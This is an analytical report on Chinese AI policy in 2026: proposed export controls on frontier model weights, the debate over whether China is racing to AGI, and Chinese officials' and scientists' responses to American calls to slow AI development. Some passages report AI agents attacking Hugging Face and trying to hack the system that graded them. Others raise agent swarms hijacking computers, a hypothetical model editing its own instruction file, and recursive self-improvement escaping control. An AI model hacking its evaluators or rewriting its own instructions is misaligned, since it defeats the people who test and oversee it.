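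The most advanced general models would also need one. A model's core technology, including its weights, qualifies if the model has at least two trillion parameters, if training it took at least 10²⁶ calculations, or if it meets a test of world-leading performance. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* describes the last test as ranking in the top ten on a leaderboard. More models will meet the two fixed thresholds each year as companies train larger ones. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max already meet the one for parameters.

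A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the controls would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The bans on malicious code fit that purpose well, but the thresholds for general models fit it less well because size and rank indicate a model's commercial value at least as much as its danger. A small model that specialised in designing viruses could fall below every threshold. The same announcement covered solar and biomedical technology, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that in recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies that give China leverage over other countries. The ministries were probably pursuing both safety and economic advantage.

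What happens to a model above the thresholds would depend on how it leaves the country.

| How a Chinese company offers the model abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| On its own servers in another country | Automatic licence possible |
| As open-source technology already in the public domain | Outside the controls |
| As a new open-source release | Streamlined procedure, such as an automatic licence |
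| By licensing the weights privately to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |

*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the exemption for APIs. This exemption makes sense for safety, since the developer can still monitor users and cut them off. The treatment of open-source releases is harder to justify on safety grounds. A company that gave its weights to one bank in India would need a full licence, while a company that gave them to everyone in the world might get a licence automatically. If the ministries mainly feared that dangerous models would reach the wrong people, they would have made the rules stricter for public releases than for sharing with a single customer.

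Concordia AI concluded in its briefing of 29 October that the controls would not end open-weight releases. Moonshot's behaviour supports this. About a week after the draft appeared, the company announced K3.1 Pro, a model of around three trillion parameters, and still planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot had probably not filtered the training data in response to the draft, because training a model that size takes much longer than a week.

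The government has still given itself a way to intervene. Colville thinks it is unclear whether automatic licences will be mere paperwork or a new form of control over open-source AI. Officials who receive an application for every major release know what is about to be exported, and can start asking for test results or delaying approval without a new law.

Part of the system has been in force since 16 October. Exporters of any of the 40 technologies must now register with the Commerce Ministry before transferring them abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal lists licensing model weights as an example of such a transfer, and warns companies not to assume the promised exemptions already apply. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a register in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks the ministry wants better data before it decides what to license.

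The ministries accepted comments on the draft until 15 November. Five days later, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm Akin, still described it as unsettled which technologies and activities companies must register. A company about to publish a very large model therefore could not be sure whether it had to register first.

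## The dispute over whether China is racing to AGI

The draft export controls of October 2026 show that Chinese officials highly value the country's most capable models. Analysts disagree about whether this means China is racing to AGI. Those who say it isn't have the most trouble explaining what Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest companies, have said and done.

### Alibaba's superintelligence speech

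On 24 September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a keynote in Hangzhou on the path to artificial superintelligence, or ASI. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* has the English text. Wu called AGI inevitable and said it was only a beginning. He described three stages. In the first, AI learns from human writing. In the second, which he thought it had reached, it uses tools to carry out tasks. In the third, it gathers raw data from the physical world, builds its own training systems and redesigns itself. For example, a carmaker now plans a new model from customer surveys, but an AI with all the data from the cars could design a far better one. Once AI improves itself, Wu said, technology will advance faster than people can imagine.

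The argument for an existential race usually relies on recursive self-improvement. Afra Wang, who later joined the spring visit to Chinese laboratories, wrote in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) that no major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence before.

Wu's firmest commitment was to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years, with more to follow. He also forecast that Alibaba's data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, which is growth of about 26% a year. He set no date for AGI or ASI. Alibaba could use most of the new equipment even if the third stage never came, because AI agents that do office work also need a lot of computing power.

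Alibaba sells computing power, so the speech was also a sales pitch. Wu predicted that the world would have only five or six "super AI clouds", and Alibaba meant to be one of them. He wanted Qwen to become the Android of AI, a free system that other companies build their products on. Someone who thought the first ASI would give its owner permanent control would be unlikely to expect five or six suppliers to share the market. Wu never mentioned the United States or what would happen to China if an American company built ASI first. He didn't discuss loss of control either, and said he was optimistic about how people and ASI would live together.

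### Tencent's researcher from OpenAI

Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, the former OpenAI researcher who spoke at AGI-Next, chief AI scientist in its CEO/President Office (Yu, *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent*, 2026). In June 2026, Yao told a Tencent conference in Beijing that his "personal goal" was to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China. CNBC (*China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees*, 2026) took this as a sign that researchers returning from Silicon Valley were bringing its vision with them. It also mentioned Wu Yonghui, who left Google DeepMind to lead ByteDance's Seed.

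A personal goal commits Tencent to much less than a company plan would. At the same event, Yao rejected the Silicon Valley idea that AI will take everyone's jobs within two years. "AI is a long-term game," he said, according to Zheng and Liao's *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism*. He wanted the AGI organisation to make useful products as well as explore new ideas, and he favoured smaller models that do basic tasks reliably. A machine-written summary of Caixin Global's (2026) profile of him describes his work on putting agents into Tencent's messaging apps.

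Tencent has hired an ambitious research leader and let him rebuild its training systems, but it has announced no deadline or separate budget for AGI. Yao was also answering critics who thought Tencent had been slow, so he had a reason to describe AI development as a long game.

### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the race to AGI is mainly between American companies. He gave his reasons for leaving China out in a 2025 article for The Wire China, written with Kristy Loke. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought today's methods were a promising step towards it but probably not enough. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it.

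China's leaders mainly wanted AI to make the economy more productive, so that it would depend less on cheap exports. When Zhipu and DeepSeek released strong models in 2024, the government responded by expanding AI+, its programme for getting industries and public services to use AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI.

*China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026) describes contests over efficiency, adoption and physical products. Chinese laboratories save memory by storing each of a model's parameters less precisely. Using 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 reduces the model to a quarter of the size. Chinese companies are also expanding robotaxi services abroad, preparing to make thousands of humanoid robots and selling phones that can order a meal by operating apps on their own.

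Brookings names Wu and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as exceptions who do talk about AGI, but they lead two of China's most important model developers. Efficiency is also weak evidence of a company's goals, because a lab short of chips needs efficient models whether it is building a phone assistant or a superintelligence. Brookings itself attributes China's approach partly to a lack of chips and money.

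### The case that it is

In early 2025 ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer points out that in 2023 the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Moonshot founder Yang Zhilin called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and MiniMax founder Yan Junjie compared the pursuit of it to the Long March. ChinaTalk nevertheless judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy.

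*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), from the American think tank Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, states outright that China and the United States are racing to build AGI. It looks beyond the well-known companies, and its main evidence is state-funded work in Wuhan. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform there, meant to spread AI through the city's industry. An institute led by Peking University has since developed a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society with millions of simulated people. Officials could use it to predict the effects of a policy or monitor how crowds move around a city.

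The researchers behind these projects hope the AI will become more general through use. A factory or city office that adopts it produces new data, the AI learns from that data, and the improved version is useful in more places. This is a form of embodied AI, which learns by acting in real or simulated surroundings. In a reply to American commentators who had praised China for focusing on applications, CSET lists other routes to AGI that China supports, including AI modelled on the brain and systems that connect AI to human brains.

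If CSET is right that spreading AI through the economy is one way of developing AGI, the AI+ programme is not evidence against a race. The advisers' doubts about today's methods are not evidence against one either. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* finds that Chinese scientists have good reasons to doubt that such models will reach human abilities, but someone with those doubts may conclude that AGI is far away or that China should fund a different route to it.

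### What "AGI" refers to

The evidence from official documents depends heavily on translation. The Skeptic notes that a couple of months after the 2023 Politburo meeting, a *People's Daily* article explained 通用人工智能 as AI that can do many tasks, in contrast to specialised AI. Hannas and his colleagues translate one of the Wuhan platform's aims as "autonomously controllable (自主可控) AGI". In Chinese policy, 自主可控 usually describes technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, so the planners may have been promising a home-grown general-purpose model.

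That explanation doesn't fit Zhu Songchun, who directs BIGAI and is chief scientist of the institute behind the social simulator. In an interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he presents Tong Tong, a simulated child, as the first AGI agent. She began in a small room with some toys on a desk. Zhu's team later gave her an apartment, a family and a town in which she has to find out who can help her solve a problem.

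Zhu clearly wants to build a general intelligence. But if Tong Tong already qualifies as AGI, Zhu is using the term for something much less powerful than the system American politicians fear. He also thinks most company leaders who talk about AGI are trying to raise money.

At WAIC in July 2026, lab staff told Asia Society's contributors that AGI meant AI "smart enough to do human work", and that it was one long-term goal among several. Human work includes AI research, so AI that met this definition could help build its own successor.

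Official plans rarely mention AGI. In February 2026, Kyle Chan's newsletter High Capacity noted that the AI+ initiative does not refer to it directly and that Xi left it out of his remarks at a special Politburo session on AI in 2025. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the same plan includes targets linked to AGI. The disagreement is probably more about whether adoption targets belong to an AGI strategy than about the plan's text.

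The five-year plan of March 2026 may be more explicit. Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *China AI Daily Synthesis* (2026) quotes it as calling for "development pathways toward general artificial intelligence". The digest is machine-written and gets the plan's number wrong, so it is weak evidence. If the quotation is right, official interest has grown a little, but one phrase in a 141-page plan is little evidence of a crash programme.

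### Words and budgets

The Skeptic mostly counts money. ChinaTalk and Brookings give these figures.

| Spender | Period | Dollars per year |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's infrastructure plan | Three years from 2025 | $17.5 billion |
| Bank of China's AI support programme | Five years from 2025 | $28 billion |
| Google | 2024 | $52.6 billion |
| Microsoft | 2024 | $75.6 billion |
| Amazon | 2024 | $77.8 billion |
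| Stargate, an American data-centre project | Intended | $100 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together | 2026 | $650 billion |

The four American companies plan to spend an average of $162.5 billion each in 2026, about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. The Bank of China's money also covers robotics, new materials and biological manufacturing, and state banks dislike risky research. When the industry ministry included AGI in a funding round, it grouped AGI with the metaverse and asked for data centres with only 1,024 chips.

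The Wuhan projects look small as well. The city's AI computing centre reached 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that figure uses the half-precision arithmetic that is usual for AI, it equals roughly 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The Wuhan researchers could reply that their method, which Zhu sums up as "small data, big tasks", needs less computing power. They may be right, in which case the size of the budget doesn't show how serious the state is about AGI.

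Absolute spending is a better guide to what a company can afford than to what it believes. According to ChinaTalk, Alibaba planned to invest more in three years than it had in the previous ten. By that measure, it was changing direction quite sharply, even though Amazon still spent far more. This is good evidence that Wu meant what he said about AI's importance, but weaker evidence about ASI, because rapidly growing demand for cloud services would justify much of the same spending.

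### Whether the chip shortage hides intent

The Believer argues that Chinese companies would build clusters as large as American ones if they could get the chips. The Skeptic replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for ten clusters of 100,000, but that the chips are scattered across small sites and many sit idle.

This is an unfair test of the companies, because Alibaba cannot take over chips that belong to a provincial government, and many of the million chips were probably much weaker than Nvidia's best. Alvin Wang Graylin, one of Asia Society's contributors, reported from WAIC that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind. Chinese laboratories still largely trained their best models on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which they used through partners abroad. The trouble they took to do so shows that they want to compete at the frontier.

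The chip shortage is a better test of the state's intentions, since the state could have pooled many of the available chips and did not. It also worsened the shortage by limiting imports of Nvidia's H200 after Washington had allowed them. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate permanently, would have imported as many H200s as it could. The limits make sense if officials expect AI to develop over decades, because a strong domestic chip industry would then be worth more than a faster start. They may still intend to overtake the United States eventually.

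### Companies and the state

In 2025, after DeepSeek's success, Liang met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The Skeptic notes that hardware companies such as Huawei had the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that the government's next work report promised AI-enabled phones and computers. The heads of Zhipu and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-chaired the launch of the Bank of China's programme, where the bank's chairman called large models a "strategic pillar for ensuring national security". Officials and laboratories clearly cooperate, and at least some of them see AI as a source of national power.

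But the state has also held companies back. Baidu had a first version of its chatbot, Ernie, in March 2023, then waited months for a licence to offer it to the general public. Baidu lost time against OpenAI as a result, so the delay is better evidence of this than the cautious speeches of vice premiers, which the Believer dismisses as diplomacy.

Graylin also found disagreement over ownership. National and local governments want shares in AI start-ups, but firms that plan to expand abroad often resist, because foreign customers may distrust a company partly owned by the Chinese state. DeepSeek and Zhipu have both taken money from state funds, which may make it harder for them to ignore the government's aims. ChinaTalk concluded that asking whether "China" is racing treats founders, investors and officials as a single actor. They agree that AI matters and that China should be good at it, but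 only some of them are trying to build AGI.

### Ambition without an existential race

Someone can want AGI, and want their country to have it first, without believing in an existential race. Whether they believe in one depends on how bad they think coming second would be.

Two imaginary officials illustrate the difference. Each must decide whether to delay a powerful model for six months of safety tests. The tests would cut the chance of a disaster from 5% to 1%, but the delay would raise the chance that a rival country reaches AGI first from 50% to 70%. Both officials rate the harm of a disaster at 100, so both value the four-percentage-point reduction in risk at 4.

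The first official rates the harm of coming second at 5, because she thinks the country would have to buy foreign technology for a few years. The delay from testing raises the chance of coming second by 20 percentage points, which is an expected harm of only 1 for her, so she runs the tests. The second official rates the harm at 100, because he thinks coming second would mean permanent subordination. For him, the delay has an expected harm of 20, so he skips the tests. Both officials want AGI and would rather be first, but only the second believes in an existential race.

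Among the Chinese executives, Wu comes closest to believing that whoever reaches AGI first wins for good. He expects AI to improve itself and progress to accelerate sharply, but he doesn't claim that the first to get there would win permanently. Gao Wen's phrase "commanding height" is closer to American talk of national rivalry, but it doesn't imply a permanent win either, because an army can retake a height it has lost.

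The government has acted more like the first official, by making companies wait for licences and turning away good chips. Its conduct would also fit a third official, who has never considered the choice because she thinks AGI is decades away. If strong new Chinese models convinced her that AGI was closer, she might start to hurry, so such models could matter even to a government that has shown little interest in AGI.

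### Xi's speech and Kimi K3

On 17 July 2026 Xi spoke at WAIC for the first time. Kristy Loke, Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 co-author, wrote in Asia Society's report on the conference that the speech was Xi's clearest statement so far of what China wants from AI. In the official English text, Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, he compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. He asks how people should "get along with thinking machines", but calls AI a tool that must always remain under human control. He wants countries to encourage open source and set up early-warning and emergency systems for AI's risks.

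Xi said AI should be a symphony of cooperation, not one country's solo performance. He celebrated the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, whose 29 founding members include no major Western democracy. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries an AI system for weather warnings.

He was addressing foreign governments that China hopes to win over, so the friendly tone is weak evidence of what he thinks. In Zhang, Zakaria and colleagues' *Kimi and Xi*, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk compared the remarks to Xi's 2017 Davos speech, which also promised openness. Within weeks of that speech, China was putting economic pressure on South Korea.

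Several analysts saw a different kind of rivalry in the speech. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes a government that wants to set the rules for AI now that Chinese models are catching up. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, thinks the popularity of open Chinese models gives China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. China could succeed at this over many years without being the first to build AGI.

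Moonshot had released Kimi K3 the day before the speech. People in America quickly discussed the release as a national contest. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, called it "a U.S. versus China question" in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The Associated Press reported in Fortune (2026) that K3 had surprised the American industry and appeared to be catching up with the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026), a Bloomberg columnist thought Chinese advances could be a "gift" to American AI companies, because the companies could cite them to argue against regulation.

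A woman working at Moonshot's fairly plain stand at WAIC told Samm Sacks, another DigiChina contributor, that K3 was "the next DeepSeek moment". Visitors could win free tokens by following the company on social media. Tsinghua CISS's commentary *Beyond the AI race* (2026) argued that the leading countries should now focus on cooperation rather than rivalry.

Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics, assumed that Moonshot had coordinated the release with the authorities. Moonshot may have done so, but any company would like to launch a product on the eve of the country's biggest AI event.

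### Whether the analysts have changed their minds

K3 led some analysts to revise their view of what Chinese companies can do. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk said it had shattered the illusion that the United States was pulling further ahead. A later article in The Wire China cited K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as evidence against the idea that Beijing's interest in practical uses shows that China does not take AGI seriously. The article is right that this idea did not describe the laboratories well. But a strong model from Moonshot is weak evidence of what officials believe, and Yang Zhilin had already wanted AGI for years.

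Loke has kept her conclusion but changed her argument for it. In 2025 she and Ó hÉigeartaigh relied largely on the advisers' doubts about AGI, but by 2026 she was relying on the government's commitment to openness. In her contribution to Asia Society's report, she writes that Beijing's emphasis on openness "implicitly rejects" an arms race in which a lead of a few months is decisive. The government's commitment looked less secure in October, when the ministries proposed export licences for the most capable models, but the proposal fits her earlier forecast of targeted limits and no blanket ban.

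ChinaTalk's staff, too, still thought that Beijing regarded AI as a normal technology. Zakaria compared this to how people treat the internet, which they want to be both widespread and secure. Schneider warned that it might be "three months away from being spectacularly wrong", and expected the government to change course if a frightening model appeared. His colleague Irene Zhang described one way this could happen, in which the state partly nationalises a leading laboratory and keeps its best model for itself. Schneider and two others gave that scenario a 15% chance.

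In 2025 ChinaTalk said it would reconsider its view if the government or major investors began to concentrate resources and changed their public statements. The latest five-year plan does give central planners more control over where data centres go, according to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. This seems intended to stop local officials from wasting money on data centres that nobody needs, rather than to pool chips to train one enormous model.

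In DigiChina's forum on Xi's speech, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observed that Chinese leaders had treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and talked about it more as those models approached the frontier. If the government had been holding back only because it was too far behind to win, one would expect it to start calling for speed at that point. Lu left open whether the new concern was sincere.

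## Chinese responses to American calls for a slowdown, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026, eight weeks after Xi's speech in Shanghai, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. This gave Chinese officials and scientists a specific proposal to accept or reject, from someone who also wanted to stop them from buying advanced chips.

### What Amodei and Altman proposed

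Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps build its own successors. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the 2023 pause letter made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He says current models can teach them a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the danger.

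Amodei proposes three steps and does not ask anyone to halt training. In the first, each laboratory would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, which Anthropic committed to immediately. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

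According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei wants democracies to slow down by no more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He fears that those projects would either lose control of their AI or use it to dominate democracies militarily. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, guarding against model theft and acting against unauthorised distillation.

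Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan American account of his later essay, he says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A country with an eight-month lead can give up at most eight months without falling behind. To gain two years, it would have to widen its lead or persuade China to slow down as well. Chip controls may help widen the lead, but they make it harder to persuade China to slow down.

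On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has postponed pretraining its next model until January.

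Amodei's position on China has barely changed. He still rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he wants coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* lists three chip bills that Amodei supports.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had agreed with Amodei in September, published his own essay the same day. Both men said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by The Free Press Journal.

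### Officials and state media in September

On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to a question about the first essay by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. Mint, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the question covered both the calls for a slowdown and the claim that a Chinese advantage would "pose grave danger" to the world. Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* points out that Guo did not comment directly on the pacing proposals. He may therefore have been complaining about fear of China rather than fear of AI, and the word "confrontation" fits that reading better.

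The Chinese government also warned about AI that month. According to Mint, the Cyberspace Administration said in its updated safety governance framework that AI could make cyberattacks more sophisticated and easier to scale. The agency also stressed the need to monitor whether the technology is moving beyond what people expect and can control. Earlier versions of the framework mostly gave advice, so the new one, which Concordia AI identifies as version 3.0, is weak evidence of how much officials would slow AI development. But it's hard to reconcile with the idea that they consider the danger a "hoax", as President Trump called it on the day Guo spoke.

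Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, came closest among officials to describing a race. In an article on 13 September, he called AI one of the main fronts of global technological competition and a new field of strategic rivalry between great powers, according to DonanımHaber's *Çin'den yapay zekada yavaşlama çağrılarına yanıt*. He also wanted China to speed up work on its systems for preventing and controlling AI risks. Chen runs an intelligence service, so his idea of *anquan* probably includes espionage and political stability as well as AI escaping human control.

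The state-run newspaper Global Times was much harsher than Guo. In an editorial quoted by Mint, it accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global AI governance. The editorial also claimed that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, an argument that assumes the risk is real. In a commentary summarised by Forbes BiH, the newspaper described his plan as first choking Chinese development to widen the gap, then offering conditional talks on slowing down. This description is unfriendly but close to the text of his plan, except that Amodei does not insist on that order.

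*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes three experts with similar views. Telecom specialist Ma Jihua said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, of a trade research academy, blamed an American habit of assuming that others would treat the United States as it would treat them. He wanted more coordination between major economies. None of the three is an AI researcher, so their remarks are better evidence of the view Global Times wanted to print than of opinion in China's laboratories.

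Ma also predicted that "no company will actually slow down." By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. However, Freedom Bunker notes that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models on 9 November. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus had also described the delay as a way to protect the model's weights from theft. Ma's prediction was too sweeping, but this one delay only slightly contradicts it.

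The experts were right that Amodei wants to keep China behind, and he is fairly open about it. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic sets out what it thinks America needs to do to stay ahead. It writes that Chinese laboratories have come close only through talent, loopholes in the chip controls and large-scale distillation. Writers at Fudan University had already examined the commercial interests and political considerations behind an essay Amodei published in June. His warnings may still be true, since a company can profit from a true warning.

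### Few replies from the people who build the models

Senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for slower development as a safety measure, according to the Bloomberg report relayed by Mint. Very few named researchers at Chinese model companies appear to have replied publicly to Amodei, and independent commentators in China have also said little. Most of the recorded responses come from officials, state media and senior advisers.

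A researcher who agreed with Amodei about safety would have had good reasons to stay quiet. By speaking up, he would have seemed to contradict the Foreign Ministry and side with someone who wanted to cut off his laboratory's chips. He might also have thought that a company with too few chips was already going slowly enough. So the silence does not show that engineers rejected the idea of a slowdown. Within weeks, Moonshot had filtered hacking material out of a model's training and ByteDance had set up its safety department. Both companies were willing to give something up for safety, but neither promised to slow its work on capabilities in general.

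### The Hong Kong forum

Senior Chinese scientists and advisers responded directly to the American calls for a slowdown on 2 December, two days after the new essays, at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology organised the forum with Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore, according to DonanımHaber. The fullest accounts of their remarks come from the South China Morning Post, as carried by The Free Press Journal.

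Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. "Development is paramount," he told the forum. He said regulators should make AI systems trustworthy and should not curb progress over any single worry. He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

Gong Ke, who heads an institute on China's AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI development, not powerful figures with vested interests. He described AI as an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He took civil aviation as his example, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

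Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who had signed the Shanghai Consensus, moderated. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) describes him as a counsellor to the State Council who frequently advises the government. He warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. DonanımHaber reports that he thinks recursive self-improvement has already begun, but would rather strengthen the monitoring of models than slow development.

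The panel therefore agreed with Amodei on more than the headlines suggested. They accepted that self-improvement was a real problem for the industry. Gao's exception could also be broad, because an AI system that trains its successor helps determine the successor's goals. If that counts as a system rewriting its own goals, Gao would restrict the same process for which Amodei proposes a waiting period. If Gao meant only a system that changes its instructions while running, the exception is much narrower. The published accounts of his remarks don't make clear which he meant.

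Xue's warning is a problem for Gao under either reading. Suppose a company trains a model to repair software and releases it in March. In June, users discover that during long tasks it edits the file containing its own instructions. Gao's rule should have applied from the start, but nobody knew that in March. A regulator who waits for proof will act three months late. Holding back every powerful model until tests rule out such behaviour would catch more such models, but it would also slow down the whole industry, which Gao wants to avoid.

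### Aviation and self-improving systems

Gong's comparison works well for incident reports. Airlines have become very safe partly because investigators publish what went wrong in a crash, so every manufacturer can learn from it. AI companies also tend to have similar failures. Amodei writes that less severe incidents like the Hugging Face attack have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If companies had to report them, a laboratory in Beijing could check its own agents for a fault that first appeared in San Francisco.

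The aviation comparison is less helpful to opponents of a slowdown. Aviation regulators approve a particular design, and a manufacturer that changes it substantially needs approval again. A self-improving AI system may produce a new design every few weeks. Under the same rule, each generation would have to wait for inspection before it could build the next, which is roughly what would happen under Amodei's 60 to 90 days.

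Regulators also ground aircraft when they find a serious fault. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, China's aviation authority grounded the model in March 2019, two days before its American counterpart did. It stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months despite Boeing's strong commercial interest in its return, so market forces didn't set the pace. Amodei appears to have used the same comparison in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, to argue the opposite of Gong's case. A passage quoted on Hacker News says that frontier models, like airplanes, should be tested and audited, and that models falling short of high safety standards should be blocked or withdrawn.

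Two further differences make AI harder to regulate than aircraft. An aircraft does not behave better because an inspector is watching, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the system that graded them. People also made aviation safe by learning from crashes and fixing the faults, but they would not be able to fix the fault after a permanent loss of control over AI.

### Whether China could accept a slowdown that keeps America ahead

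Amodei's first two steps don't need China's consent, because they apply to companies in democratic countries. Only the third does, and its terms offer China very little. America would withhold its best chips whether or not the Chinese government agreed to a speed limit, and agreeing would keep Chinese laboratories behind when they might otherwise catch up. China would have reason to agree only if it valued a lower risk of disaster more than the chance of catching up.

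Countries sometimes accept agreements that leave a rival ahead. Most of the world has given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while five countries, including China, keep theirs. In return, the others received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. A similar bargain for AI might allow China more chips for data centres it opened to inspectors, but Amodei insists on the export controls, which leaves little room for that trade.

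The New Indian Express applies a game-theory paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to this problem. The paper models two competitors who can each pause or race, depending on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and how sure they are that a prize exists. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The columnist thinks Amodei expects this outcome and tries to prevent it by restricting chips. In the model, however, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, the warnings from Xue and the Cyberspace Administration matter more to Amodei's plan than another round of export controls.

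Verification would remain a problem even if both governments wanted a deal. The same column points out that satellites could count the missiles limited by American-Soviet treaties. But from the outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Inspectors would have to go inside, and neither government is likely to welcome the other's inspectors into its best laboratories.

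America may be able to slow down without Chinese agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which alone should put them some 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Chinese companies close about half of that gap through distillation. If American companies kept their new models private for six more months, Chinese companies would have roughly six months less progress to learn from, so the gap between released models might hardly change.

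These estimates are rough, and delaying releases is not the same as slowing research. ChinaTalk expects that limits on computing power or on automated AI research would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. If the estimates are about right, they partly support the Chinese critics, since American companies could slow down and still stay ahead. They also weaken Amodei's warning that China could take over if America slowed by more than its present lead.

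Some Americans think Amodei asks too little of the United States. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that Americans were serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. That would at least answer Ma's complaint that the companies want only others to slow down, but it would be risky, because nobody knows how China would respond. If China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

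Bauschard warns that the opposite policy, an American attempt to secure the lead, could cause the conflict it was supposed to prevent. If Beijing believed that America was about to gain an overwhelming advantage, it might act while it still could, for instance against Taiwan.

### Refusing to slow down and racing

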